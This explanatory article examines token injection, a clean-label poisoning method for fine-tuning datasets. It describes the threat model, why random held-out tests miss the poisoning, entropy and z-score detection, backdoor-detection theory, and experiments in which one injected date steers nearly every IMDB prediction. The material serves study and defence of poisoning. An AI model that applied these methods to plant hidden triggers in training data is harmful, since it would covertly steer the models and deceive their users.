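# Token injection in fine-tuning datasets: how a dataset's creator could steer a language model, and how to detect it

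## Fine-tuning on other people's data, and who controls what

Token injection is a way of tampering with a language model's training data. A dataset's publisher adds a small piece of text, such as a date, to examples with one particular label. A model trained on the dataset can learn to associate the text with the label, and may then give that label whenever the text appears in an input, regardless of the rest of the input. Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) named the technique Seamless Spurious Token Injection (SSTI) in *LoRA Users Beware*. Their group, at Brown University, has done most of the published work on it.

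### Tokens, labels and shortcuts

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. In the injection studies, "one token" often means one inserted item, such as a full date, which the model's software may split into several pieces.

Text classification means assigning a text one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter, for example, uses two labels. The Brown group most often used IMDB, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The group also used financial texts, multiple-choice questions that test common sense, and short biographies labelled with the person's occupation.

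Sekhsaria and colleagues chose classification because, with only two or five labels, it is much easier to separate the parts of the input that ought to matter from the parts that ought not. This is hard when a model predicts the next word of a text, because every token in its vocabulary is a possible answer. Their evidence therefore concerns classifiers, and it may not carry over unchanged to a chatbot that writes free text.

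For such a task, people usually fine-tune a language model instead of training one from scratch. They take a model that a company has already trained on a vast amount of general text and train it further on a much smaller set of labelled examples. Collecting these examples is slow, so many people download a set that a stranger has put online.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. In the standard example from image recognition, most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a classifier can score well by checking for green at the bottom of the picture. It does well on new photographs of the same kind but badly on a cow on a beach. Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, traces the general problem back to Karl Pearson in 1897. In token injection, someone deliberately adds a spurious correlation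 to the training data.

### LoRA

Nearly all the SSTI experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021 and that needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. The later argument about whether LoRA makes token injection worse depends on how LoRA works.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices of numbers, the weights. Take one such matrix, W, with 4096 rows and 4096 columns, a common size in models with several billion parameters. It holds 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 weights, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every one of them. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction to it:

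W′ = W + BA

Here B is a matrix with 4096 rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and 4096 columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so the sum makes sense, but training adjusts only the entries of B and A. The number r is the rank. At rank 8 the two matrices together hold 4096 × 8 + 8 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of what W holds. At rank 1 the count is 8,192, and at rank 64 it is 524,288. (Implementations usually multiply BA by a fixed constant as well, which leaves the count alone.)

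The rank also limits what the correction can do. If x is the list of 4096 numbers that reaches this layer, the layer computes Wx + B(Ax). The matrix A reduces x to r numbers, and B turns those into an adjustment to the layer's output. At rank 1, the layer's whole correction depends on a single weighted sum of the input. That leaves very little room for a subtle understanding of film criticism, though it may be enough for detecting one recurring item.

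LoRA usually attaches corrections to several of a model's layers. Shi, Cheng and Li (2026) showed in *Formalising the Logit Shift Induced by LoRA* that, to a first approximation, the change in the model's output scores is the sum of the changes that each layer's correction makes separately, plus a remainder for interactions between layers. Small corrections can therefore add up to a large shift towards one label.

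The rank a user sets for LoRA limits how many dimensions the update can use, and training often stays well under that limit. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping point out that the set rank does not reliably match the number of dimensions the finished update uses. A LoRA model that scores as well as a fully fine-tuned one also need not have reached the same solution. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the weight matrices that the two methods produce and found that their internal structure differs markedly.

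The trained B and A matrices fit in a small file, an adapter, which the user loads on top of the unchanged base model. The saving explains LoRA's popularity. Mateos Salles notes that full fine-tuning of a model with billions of parameters is out of reach for many researchers, companies and hobbyists. These people are probably also the least able to pay for their own labelled data, so they will often use LoRA with someone else's dataset.

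### The threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can see and change, and what they want. The threat model for token injection has four steps.

1. A creator publishes a dataset for some classification task. Some of the examples with one label contain an extra token. Every label is correct.
2. A user downloads the dataset, fine-tunes a model on most of it and measures accuracy on the part held back. The score looks good.
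3. The user puts the model to work on new text.
4. Someone who knows about the token adds it to a text that the model will classify, and the model returns the label that went with the token in training.

| Party | Sees | Controls | Has no say over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset creator | The texts and labels before release | What the dataset contains | The base model, the rank, the training settings, any cleaning that the user does |
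| User who fine-tunes | The whole published dataset, the model, the test scores | Cleaning, training, testing, deployment | How the dataset came to be as it is |
| Person who submits text | Their own input, sometimes the model's answer | The wording of that input | The data, the training, the weights |

A dataset's creator has less control than someone who publishes a doctored model. The model's publisher can set the weights directly and check the result before release, whereas the dataset's creator has to publish the data and hope that a model someone else trains on it learns the association. Still, Sekhsaria and colleagues found the effect in models from three families, and one inserted item per example was enough to steer nearly every prediction on IMDB.

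In principle, the user is in the best position to detect the injected tokens, since they are visible in the training text, but they are hard to notice. IMDB's test portion alone has 25,000 reviews, more than anyone will read. A date in a film review or a country's name in a financial report looks odd only to someone who counts how often it occurs under each label. A careful user might check the labels in a sample of a few hundred examples, but would find no errors because the labels are correct.

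The fourth step is easy to overlook, but it matters because the creator's influence ends when training ends. The learned association has no effect until the token appears in the model's input, so an attacker needs a way to get text to the model. How hard that is varies widely. Anyone who can send an e-mail can supply input to a filter that sorts messages to a public complaints address. A classifier that sorts a company's own meeting minutes takes input only from employees, so an outsider who has poisoned its training data may still have no way to trigger the association. Anyone assessing the risk to a particular system should therefore find out early whose text the model reads and how that text is processed first. For instance, a cleaning step that strips markup from every input would also remove a token that consisted of markup.

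The person at step four could be someone other than the creator. The creator might tell others about the token, or a third party might study the public dataset, find the pattern and exploit it. Defenders can study the dataset in the same way, with the advantage that they can do so before they train.

The experiments do not test how hard the fourth step is. In the IMDB test just mentioned, Sekhsaria and colleagues put the token into every test input and recorded what the model did. This is a reasonable way to learn whether the association exists and how strong it is, but it does not measure how often a real attacker could get that far.

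### Why the usual test misses it

The check at step two fails because the training and test data both come from the downloaded dataset. A user normally splits it at random, trains on the larger part and tests on the smaller. If the token goes with one label in the whole dataset, it goes with that label in both parts.

As an extreme example, suppose the held-back part contains 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and every positive one carries the token. A model that has learned only to answer "positive" when the token is present and "negative" when it is absent gets all 1,000 right. Without the tokens, the same model answers "negative" every time and gets 500 right, no better than random guessing. The user sees only the first score. Because the shortcut raises test accuracy, a user who compares several datasets or training runs by that measure may well prefer the compromised one.

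The researchers avoid this problem because they added the tokens themselves and kept the original data. They test each trained model twice, once on a clean test set and once on a test set with tokens added the same way as in training, and compare the results. A user who does not know the token cannot build the second set, and a clean version of the data may not exist.

Researchers who study shortcuts usually recommend testing a model on data from a different source. Sekhsaria and colleagues cite HANS, a collection of examples that other researchers wrote to catch language models relying on superficial cues when they judge whether one sentence follows from another. Someone using another person's dataset can do the same by independently gathering a few hundred examples, ideally from the setting where the model will be used. Testing on these examples would immediately expose the token-checking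 model described above.

Testing on independent text would not expose everything, because a model can learn the task properly and also learn an association with the injected token. If the test text doesn't contain the token, nothing triggers the association and the model does well. A good score on fresh data is therefore evidence that the model can do its job on ordinary inputs, but almost no evidence of how it would respond to an unusual one. To find that out, the user has to search for the token in the dataset or for signs of it in the trained model.

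### Accidents with the same result

The same problem can arise without malicious intent. Datasets scraped from the web are full of debris. Mateos Salles mentions leftover HTML (the markup code of web pages) and inconsistent formatting, and Sekhsaria and colleagues add templated prompts and regularities in metadata. This debris does little harm if it is spread evenly across the labels, but it causes trouble if it isn't. For example, if a set of product reviews comes from two websites, with most of the favourable reviews from a site whose paragraph tags survived the download and most of the unfavourable ones from a site whose tags did not, a paragraph tag will predict a favourable review.

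The problem extends beyond classifiers of this kind. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that the data used to align models with users' intentions often contains such correlations too, from biases or artefacts of how the dataset was built.

An accidental tag and a deliberate one have the same effect in training, because training uses only the text and the labels. An accidental tag may keep appearing in ordinary inputs and causing errors, though at first nobody knows what it does. When the tag was injected deliberately, somebody already knows which token to use to steer the model. A method that finds tokens with a suspiciously close tie to one label should help in both cases, though it cannot establish who put them there. It also has to allow for words that predict a label for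 good reason, such as "excellent" in a film review.

### Where the research comes from

The first preprint of *LoRA Users Beware* appeared in June 2025. Pradyut Sekhsaria and Marcel Mateos Salles, who contributed equally, wrote it with Hai Huang of the software company Atlassian and Randall Balestriero of Brown. That version covered five models, with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, and the four datasets described above. A revised version followed in October 2025.

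*Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, a companion paper on the 2025 programme of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, proposes having a language model reword each training example in the hope of removing the injected token. Its abstract calls this a partial defence against easy cases. By 2026 the group was more pessimistic. According to the abstract of *LoRA Users Beware* in the listings of ICLR, another large conference, no existing checker or preprocessor can sanitise a dataset. That is a sweeping conclusion to draw from the handful of tools the group tried.

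The paper's ICLR listing refers to a spotlight talk at *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, a one-day ICLR workshop in Rio de Janeiro on 27 April 2026, not to the main conference. The workshop used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, and the organisers picked 20 papers for spotlights and another 124 for posters. Its papers are non-archival, meaning they do not count as formal publications and their authors can still submit them elsewhere.

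Also in April 2026, Mateos Salles completed an honours thesis at Brown, supervised by Balestriero. It brings the papers together and adds experiments on a variant of LoRA, on models that handle images as well as text, and on grammar correction as a way of cleaning data. The thesis repeats many of the preprint's results, including the IMDB figures for a single token, so where they agree, they count as one piece of evidence. Independent replication would be stronger evidence than another paper from the same group.

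The group describes its framework inconsistently. Mateos Salles insists that it "is not a backdoor attack" and that nobody should use it maliciously. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is in the input, which is arguably what the experiments produce. Elsewhere in the thesis, he calls the mechanism analogous to backdoor techniques and warns that bad actors could poison fine-tuning data. The group is more direct in its June 2025 preprint, which refers to "malevolent parties" who control a model's behaviour.

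The statements are consistent if the denial is about purpose. The group built SSTI to study how models come to rely on shortcuts. Someone designing a real backdoor would try to disguise the tokens and keep the model's behaviour normal on clean text, but the group did not. Even so, a dataset creator with worse intentions could use the same method and produce the same model.

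## Theory: telling an injected token from an honest one

Searching a dataset for injected tokens requires a rule for which tokens to suspect, and the rule has to allow for honest words such as "excellent" that naturally correlate with a label. Researchers measure the link between a token and a label with conditional entropy or the z-score, which can disagree. According to a more general argument from work on images, no method can separate planted patterns from natural ones without assumptions about the data.

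### Conditional entropy

Sekhsaria and colleagues define a spurious token by its entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Take all the examples that contain a token t, pick one at random, and ask how uncertain its label is. The answer is

H(y|t) = −Σ p(y|t) log₂ p(y|t)

Here p(y|t) is the share of those examples that have label y, and the sum runs over all the labels. Entropy is measured in bits. If the examples split evenly between two labels, the entropy is 1 bit. If 80% have one label and 20% the other, it is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322, or about 0.72 bits. If they all have the same label, it is 0. The maximum increases with the number of labels. It is 2.32 bits for the five answers of a multiple-choice question and 4.81 bits for the 28 occupations in the Brown group's biographies.

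The group calls a set S of tokens spurious for a label if H(y|t) is far lower for every token in S than for any token outside it. The definition doesn't specify how much lower. It compares tokens with each other because a low entropy can result from a lopsided dataset. If 90% of all examples are positive, even an irrelevant word has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

The group plotted this quantity for the tokens in clean copies of its four datasets and found few or none with low entropy. In ordinary data, then, one token rarely determines the label almost by itself.

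The plots leave out every token that occurs in fewer than 50 examples. The group doesn't explain this cutoff, but one reason to use it is that rare words can have zero entropy by chance. A word that occurs in a single example always has an entropy of 0. In a balanced two-class dataset, an irrelevant word that occurs in five examples has a one in 16 chance of landing in the same class every time, so about 625 of 10,000 such words would have zero entropy. For a word in 50 examples, the chance is below one in 500 trillion.

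The formula doesn't take the task into account, so it captures only part of what "spurious" means. If honest reviewers used a word only in praise, that word would also have to be in S, because every token outside S must have much higher entropy. Sekhsaria and colleagues acknowledge that some links between tokens and labels are meaningful, say they are concerned with the irrelevant ones, and call their definition a first step. Someone who knows the task still has to decide which tokens are irrelevant.

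The definition also applies to each token separately, though the group notes that it extends to sequences. Counting tokens separately can miss injected dates, because the group's software can generate a new date for each example, and any exact date may then occur only once or twice. A defender should therefore count categories such as "any date" or "any markup tag" as well as individual words.

### The z-score

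Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, approach the matter as a statistical test. They start from the assumption that a word has nothing to do with the label. In a balanced two-class dataset, the examples that contain the word should then divide between the classes like the tosses of a fair coin. The z-score measures how far the actual division departs from that, relative to the departures that chance would produce:

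z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word is unrelated to the label. The denominator is the typical difference between p̂ and p₀ due to chance, which shrinks as n grows. With two balanced classes, p₀ is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to z = 2(p̂ − 0.5)√n.

*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the score to search for planted triggers, and the adapted score worked well as a filter against inserted words. The paper sets p₀ to the label's share of the whole dataset, so if 70% of the examples are positive, p₀ for the positive label is 0.7. It counts each example once, however often the word appears in it, whereas Gardner and colleagues count every appearance.

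A test on every word in a vocabulary needs a strict threshold. Gardner and colleagues applied theirs to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so at the usual 1% significance level, about 280 irrelevant words would fail the test by chance. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests and puts the threshold at a z-score of about 5. In a balanced two-class dataset with the same number of distinct words, a word in 50 examples would reach this threshold only if about 85% of them had the same label, while a word in 2,000 examples would need only 55.5%.

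### A worked example

The table shows four invented tokens in a balanced dataset of positive and negative film reviews.

| Token | Reviews that contain it | Share positive | Entropy (bits) | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected token | 200 | 100% | 0 | 14.1 |
| Honest sentiment word | 2,000 | 80% | 0.72 | 26.8 |
| Common word such as "to" | 20,000 | 52% | 0.999 | 5.7 |
| Rare surname | 3 | 100% | 0 | 1.7 |

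For the injected token, z = 2 × 0.5 × √200 ≈ 14.1. For the sentiment word, z = 2 × 0.3 × √2,000 ≈ 26.8. The sentiment word is therefore more suspicious by z-score, although the injected token is more suspicious by entropy.

The rankings differ because entropy depends only on how one-sided a token's labels are, while the z-score also depends on how many examples contain the token. The rare surname therefore ties with the injected token on entropy but has a low z-score. The word "to" gets a high z-score because a slight imbalance across 20,000 reviews is very unlikely to be chance. Common words stand out in real data too. Gardner and colleagues found that the two words most strongly tied to SNLI's "neutral" label were "for" and "to".

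A defender can calculate each token's entropy and z-score, then look first at tokens with an entropy near 0 and a high z-score. In the table, only the injected token meets both conditions. Honest words rarely appear under just one label across hundreds of examples, since people negate them, quote them and use them sarcastically. The injections in the published experiments would stand out even more. At the lowest injection level on IMDB, the Brown group altered a quarter of one class, or about 3,125 reviews. If the insertion were counted as a single item and appeared nowhere else, it would have an entropy of 0 and a z-score of about 56.

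A leftover paragraph tag in the same 200 reviews would have the same two scores, so the scores can't show whether someone planted a token on purpose. There is also no natural gap between the scores of planted and honest words. He et al. found that triggers usually lay at least 18 standard deviations from the average z-score in a dataset, but some harmless words did too.

### Which correlations count as spurious

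Gardner and colleagues would not accept the sentiment word in the table as honest. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and praise. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader judges the whole text. On this view, the correlation reflects how reviewers happen to write.

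Their account of how such correlations arise explains why honest datasets are full of them. Suppose that people assembling a dataset draw reviews from a perfectly balanced source, but discard each negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and draw again. The share of "amazing" reviews that are positive then settles at 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if they discard half of the negative ones. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged but raises the z-score, which grows with the square root of n. A large honest dataset will therefore contain many words that fail the test.

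Models learn from these mild imbalances as well as from the extreme ones. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to a language model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher on the high-scoring words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar task with about a hundredth of the data, the difference was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the figures may not carry over to whole sentences.

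In a reply titled *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that this definition groups very different correlations together. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the sentiment positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes it negative. Eisenstein would therefore ask whether changing the word changes the correct label. If it doesn't, the correlation isn't directly causal and will probably fail on data from other sources. By this standard, correlation with the label is necessary but not sufficient for a word to be a spurious feature, and telling the cases apart requires knowledge of the task.

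Eisenstein's test suits token injection well because deleting an inserted date from a film review would not change the label any reader gives it, whereas deleting "excellent" might. A person can apply the test in minutes to a short list of tokens taken from the counts. The test also flags some natural patterns. For example, a popular actor's name may appear more often in good reviews, although changing the name should not change the sentiment of the text.

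### Hats and tennis balls

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that, in general, detection requires assumptions. Earlier defences mostly treated poisoned examples as outliers. Good statistical methods exist for removing outliers, but they require knowing roughly how the clean data are distributed, and nobody knows this for photographs. The paper proposes treating a trigger as one more feature of the data, like whiskers or a grassy background.

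They support this with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. A model trained on the result was more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Some real photographs show cats in hats, so a detector has no obvious basis for flagging the altered ones. In the second, they left the training data unchanged. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to another picture can make a model answer "tennis ball". The ball is therefore a trigger by most definitions of a backdoor.

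The hat closely resembles an injected token, since it is an ordinary object added to correctly labelled examples of one class. The tennis ball corresponds to an honest word that strongly pushes the model toward one label. In SNLI, the word "nobody" appears almost only in examples labelled "contradiction", so someone could exploit it without changing the dataset.

These examples make the conclusion plausible but don't prove it. They show that some triggers look like natural features, and that a detector which flags every strong feature will also flag legitimate ones. Later theory is consistent with this. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a small neural network to derive how training on poisoned examples forms a detector for the trigger inside the network.

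If Khaddaj and colleagues are right, every defence that works must rest on some assumption, even if its designers don't state it. They sort existing defences into four families and describe a way each can fail.

Some defences rely on poisoned and clean examples forming separate groups in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. These defences work against many attacks but fail if an attacker who knows about them designs the poison so that the groups overlap. Other defences rely on the trigger having a particular form, such as a small patch, but a hat can also be a trigger.

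Another family of methods assumes that training on poisoned examples does not help the model with clean ones. This is reasonable when the attacker has changed the labels, because a horse labelled "dog" teaches the model the wrong label. The assumption can fail for clean-label poisoning such as token injection, because a positive review with a date in it is still a useful example of a positive review.

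The last family of defences assumes that each feature a model needs occurs in more clean examples than the attacker can alter. They can guarantee mathematically that no attack below a certain size will succeed. However, many useful features of real data are rare, so these defences either protect against only a few poisoned examples or make the model much less accurate.

### The trigger as the strongest feature

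Khaddaj and colleagues offer an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by how much a model gains from one more example. Let g(k) be the average output of models on examples that have the feature, when exactly k examples with the feature are in the training data and the example under test is not. "Output" here means the score for the example's label minus the highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature at k is then

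s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A few pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Adding more pictures that contain sky has little effect.

The assumption is tied to the attack's success. Without poisoned examples, the model should not give the attacker's label to triggered inputs, so g(0) is low. The attack works when all p poisoned examples are included, so g(p) is high, and g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature with the same number of examples were even stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have good reason to flag it first.

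To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they use datamodels, an earlier technique that approximates a model's output on one image as a sum of weights, one for each training image used. They show that a feature's strength is approximately the average amount that training images with the feature help the model on other images that have it, minus the average amount that training images without the feature help on those images. The poisoned images should therefore be the group whose members help one another most.

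If the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature with p examples by more than 2pC√ε·n^¼, the group with the highest score is guaranteed to be exactly the set of poisoned images. Here n is the number of training images, ε is the bound on the datamodels' average squared error, and C is a constant. Finding that group exactly is too hard at full scale, so Khaddaj and colleagues run an approximate search from many random starting points, score each image by how often it appears in the results, and delete the top 10%. The guarantee does not cover this approximation, so evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

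They ran eight experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the images. They changed the poisoned images' labels in half the experiments and kept them correct in the other half. For each experiment, they trained 100,000 small models on random halves of the data. Without a defence, accuracy on triggered images was between 11% and 76%. After the deletions, it was between 83% and 85%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

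The assumption failed at first in one experiment, with 5% of the images poisoned. Half the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that the trigger worked about as well as it could, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was essentially zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem. The argument from g(0) to g(p) establishes only that the curve is steep somewhere, and the method has to measure it there. Khaddaj and colleagues could see what had gone wrong because they knew which images they had poisoned, but a defender would have to try several subset sizes.

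Khaddaj and colleagues' comparison of their strongest-feature method with one by Jin and colleagues is especially relevant to token injection. Jin's method assumes that poisoned examples do not help with clean ones. It gave better accuracy on triggered images in six of the eight experiments, but did worse in the two where the trigger was added to correctly labelled pictures. With 10% of the images poisoned in this way, it reached 71% accuracy on triggered images, against 85% for the strongest-feature method. Khaddaj and colleagues had predicted this weakness from the method's assumption.

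Computing time is a serious obstacle to using their method on language models. The Brown group needed about 12 minutes to fine-tune its smallest model on IMDB and about 11 hours for its 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Run one after another, 100,000 such jobs would take more than two years for the small model and about 125 years for the large one. A defender would need a way to estimate the weights with much less computation.

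### From images to words

A defender can find candidate features more easily in text than in images. Nobody can list every pattern that might appear in a photograph, and a hat looks different in every picture. But a dataset contains a finite number of distinct words, and a computer can count how often each one appears under each label in seconds, without training a model. This largely solves the problem of finding candidates when the injected feature is a single word. If the hats on the cats had been a word in positive reviews, a table of these counts would have shown the connection.

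The advantage shrinks when the trigger is not a single word. A vocabulary of 28,000 words yields about 392 million pairs, and many will look suspicious by chance. Some attacks use a sentence structure as the trigger, and He et al. found that even these disturb the counts of individual words, though less clearly than an inserted word does.

A theorem makes the difference between whole examples and single words more exact. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider a detector that tries to decide whether a dataset is poisoned. The detector sees all the training data and knows the true distribution of clean data, but it doesn't know the attack. Poisoned examples must also differ from clean ones by some minimum amount. They prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector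 there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than chance. If there are finitely many, the number of training examples the detector needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples.

By their bound, a detector that errs at most 10% of the time needs at least 10 training examples for Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements, and at least 10^3697 for CIFAR-10. The same formula gives about 10^443 for texts of 200 words from a vocabulary of 28,000. Detecting every conceivable attack is therefore as infeasible in text as in images.

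Detection is more feasible when the defender looks for something specific. If the defender records only whether each review contains a certain token and whether it is positive, there are just four possible kinds of example. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection succeeds when the number of possible examples is small enough. Their second theorem bounds the chance of error below one in 10^20 for a token that is rare in clean text and that someone has added to 3,125 of 25,000 reviews. The chance of error remains negligible even if the defender searches through all 28,000 words.

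That calculation still assumes that the defender knows what clean reviews look like, which someone with only the published dataset does not. The defender can use a sample of reviews from another source to estimate how often dates normally occur and with which label. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work in particular settings, and conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the data or the attack. Counting words assumes that the trigger is a word or a recognisable kind of item, which is true of the published token injections.

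*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses a stronger definition of undetectability, under which no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. That definition concerns a malicious trainer who delivers the finished model, not a dataset's creator.

Because natural features can resemble triggers, researchers should also measure how often detectors raise false alarms. A detector that flags every dataset would catch every attack but be useless. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all studies of defences test only on backdoored models and omit the rate of false alarms on clean ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also raises the concern that a clean model may have natural weaknesses that a detector mistakes for a backdoor. An attacker could exploit such a weakness too, so the alarm may indicate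 a real risk even if nobody planted a backdoor.

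## Experiments with injected tokens

Sekhsaria and colleagues measured how strongly an injected token affects a model by adding tokens to copies of four datasets, fine-tuning models on the copies with LoRA, and comparing the models' answers on text with and without the tokens. They used two Arctic models from Snowflake, two OpenELM models from Apple and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from Meta. They later added a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and ran one test on a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral.

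### How the experiments work

The group's software selects one label, picks a random share of the training examples with that label, and inserts tokens into their text. It leaves the other examples alone and changes no labels. The group varied four things:

- the share of that label's examples with a token (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%)
- the amount inserted into each of them (one token, or tokens equal to 5% or 10% of the text's length)
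- the kind of token (dates, country names or HTML tags)
- the position (the beginning, the end or a random place)

At the lowest amount of injection, a film review contains one stray date. At the highest, an example review that the group prints contains 14 dates, which any reader would notice.

In most experiments, the injected test set has the same kind of token as the training data, attached to the same label and in the same share of examples. If dates were injected into positive reviews in training, they appear only in positive reviews in the test set, so a date always indicates the correct label.

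### A date in every review

The clearest evidence of control comes from an experiment that used a different test. The group fine-tuned models on IMDB with a date at a random position in every review of one class. They then put a date into all 25,000 test reviews, half of them positive and half negative, and counted how many the models assigned to each class.

| Training data | Test reviews classed as negative | Test reviews classed as positive |
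|---|---|---|
| No injected tokens | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| A date in every negative review | 24,686 | 314 |
| A date in every positive review | 512 | 24,488 |

The date overrode almost everything else in the text. The model in the second row must have labeled at least 12,186 of the 12,500 positive test reviews (97%) as negative, and the model in the third row must have labeled at least 11,988 of the 12,500 negative reviews (96%) as positive.

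Mateos Salles describes the "base model" in the paper's first row as a model with ordinary fine-tuning and no injected tokens, so it is a proper control, although the label could also mean a model without any fine-tuning. This model put 1,503 more reviews in the negative class than belong there, so its accuracy was at most 94%.

Neither the paper nor the thesis identifies the model that produced these counts. It was probably one of the Arctic models, which have 22 million and 335 million parameters, because most of the paper's IMDB results come from them. On their project page, Sekhsaria and colleagues write that a single token can also manipulate models with more than a billion parameters, but the page shows the same unlabelled table and no counts for a larger model.

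The training data in this experiment were also as favourable to the shortcut as possible, because the date alone separated the two classes. If only half of the positive reviews have a date, the model still needs the text to classify the rest. For conditions like this, the group mostly reports a different measure, the accuracy gap.

### What the accuracy gap measures

The accuracy gap is a model's balanced accuracy on the injected test set minus its balanced accuracy on the clean one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so a large class does not dominate the result. With one token per review, accuracy on injected text rose as the LoRA rank increased, while accuracy on clean text stayed mostly flat. The gap reflects mistakes on clean text that the token corrects, not a decline in the model's performance, although the group calls it "accuracy degradation".

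A model that makes few mistakes therefore can't have a large gap. Suppose a dataset has k labels, and the token appears in a share q of the test examples with one label. Without the token, the model gets a share a of those examples right. If the two test sets contain the same texts apart from the tokens, the gap is at most

q(1 − a)/k

The gap reaches this maximum when the token makes the model right every time. With tokens in half of one IMDB class, a model with 90% accuracy can have a gap of at most 0.5 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. For a model with 96% accuracy, the limit is 1 point. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had gaps between 0.8 and 1 point in this setting, the smallest in the IMDB comparison. This could mean that the dates had little effect on the model's predictions, or equally that the model always predicted the class associated with the date but had few mistakes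 left to correct.

The number of labels also matters. The table gives the gaps that Sekhsaria and colleagues report for aggressive injection into half of one class, alongside the largest gap possible for a model that gets every example in that class wrong.

| Dataset | Labels | Training / test examples | Reported gaps (points) | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 25,000 / 25,000 | 0.8–20.1 | 25 |
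| Financial texts | 3 | 4,550 / 506 | 0–7.5 | 16.7 |
| CommonSenseQA | 5 | 9,740 / 1,220 | 3.0–10.0 | 10 |
| Biographies | 28 | 257,000 / 99,100 | 0–1.1 | 1.8 |

For the biographies, a gap of 1 point is more than half of the largest gap possible. On CommonSenseQA, the multiple-choice dataset, the largest gap was 10.04 points, and several runs reached exactly that number. (The extra 0.04 probably comes from rounding when the software picks half of an odd number of questions.) A gap that large requires a model that almost never picks the marked answer when the token is absent and always picks it when the token is present. The token has complete control over such a model, but the model hasn't learned to answer the questions, so the result doesn't show that a token can override what a model has learned. In an early draft, Sekhsaria and colleagues acknowledged that their models did poorly on CommonSenseQA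 and the biographies.

A gap of zero is also ambiguous. The smallest Arctic model had a gap of zero on the financial texts and the biographies at rank 1. It may have resisted the tokens, or it may have learned so little that it gave the same answer to everything.

A more direct test is to add the token to texts with a different label and count how many answers change. The group did this in the IMDB experiment with a date in every test review, and again in its later tests of paraphrasing as a defence. There are no such counts for the other models and datasets. For these, the gap can show that a model uses the token, but a small gap is weak evidence that an attacker would fail.

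### Position, kind and variety of tokens

The group compared token positions on the larger Arctic model, injecting tokens into half of the texts in one IMDB class. At a given rank and amount of injection, the gaps for tokens at the beginning, at the end and in random places differed by at most 0.21 points. A defender who inspects only the first or last line of each text would therefore miss injections elsewhere that work about as well.

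The paper draws the same conclusion about the kind of token, in a section titled "Token Location and Type Don't Matter", but the figures support this less well. All three kinds of token had some effect, but with one token per review at rank 1, the lowest rank, dates had far more than the others. The gap was 4.2 points for dates but only 0.7 for both country names and HTML tags. With one token per review at rank 64, the gaps were much closer, at 3.6, 3.0 and 2.8 points respectively, and with aggressive injection at that rank they were nearly equal. These differences are more informative than differences between models because the model and the dataset were the same throughout.

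Part of this may come from counting each inserted item as one token, even if the model's tokenizer splits it into several. Many HTML tags also come in pairs, and the group's program inserts the opening and closing tags together as one item. "A single token" therefore means a different amount of text for each kind of item, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of one token in the model's vocabulary.

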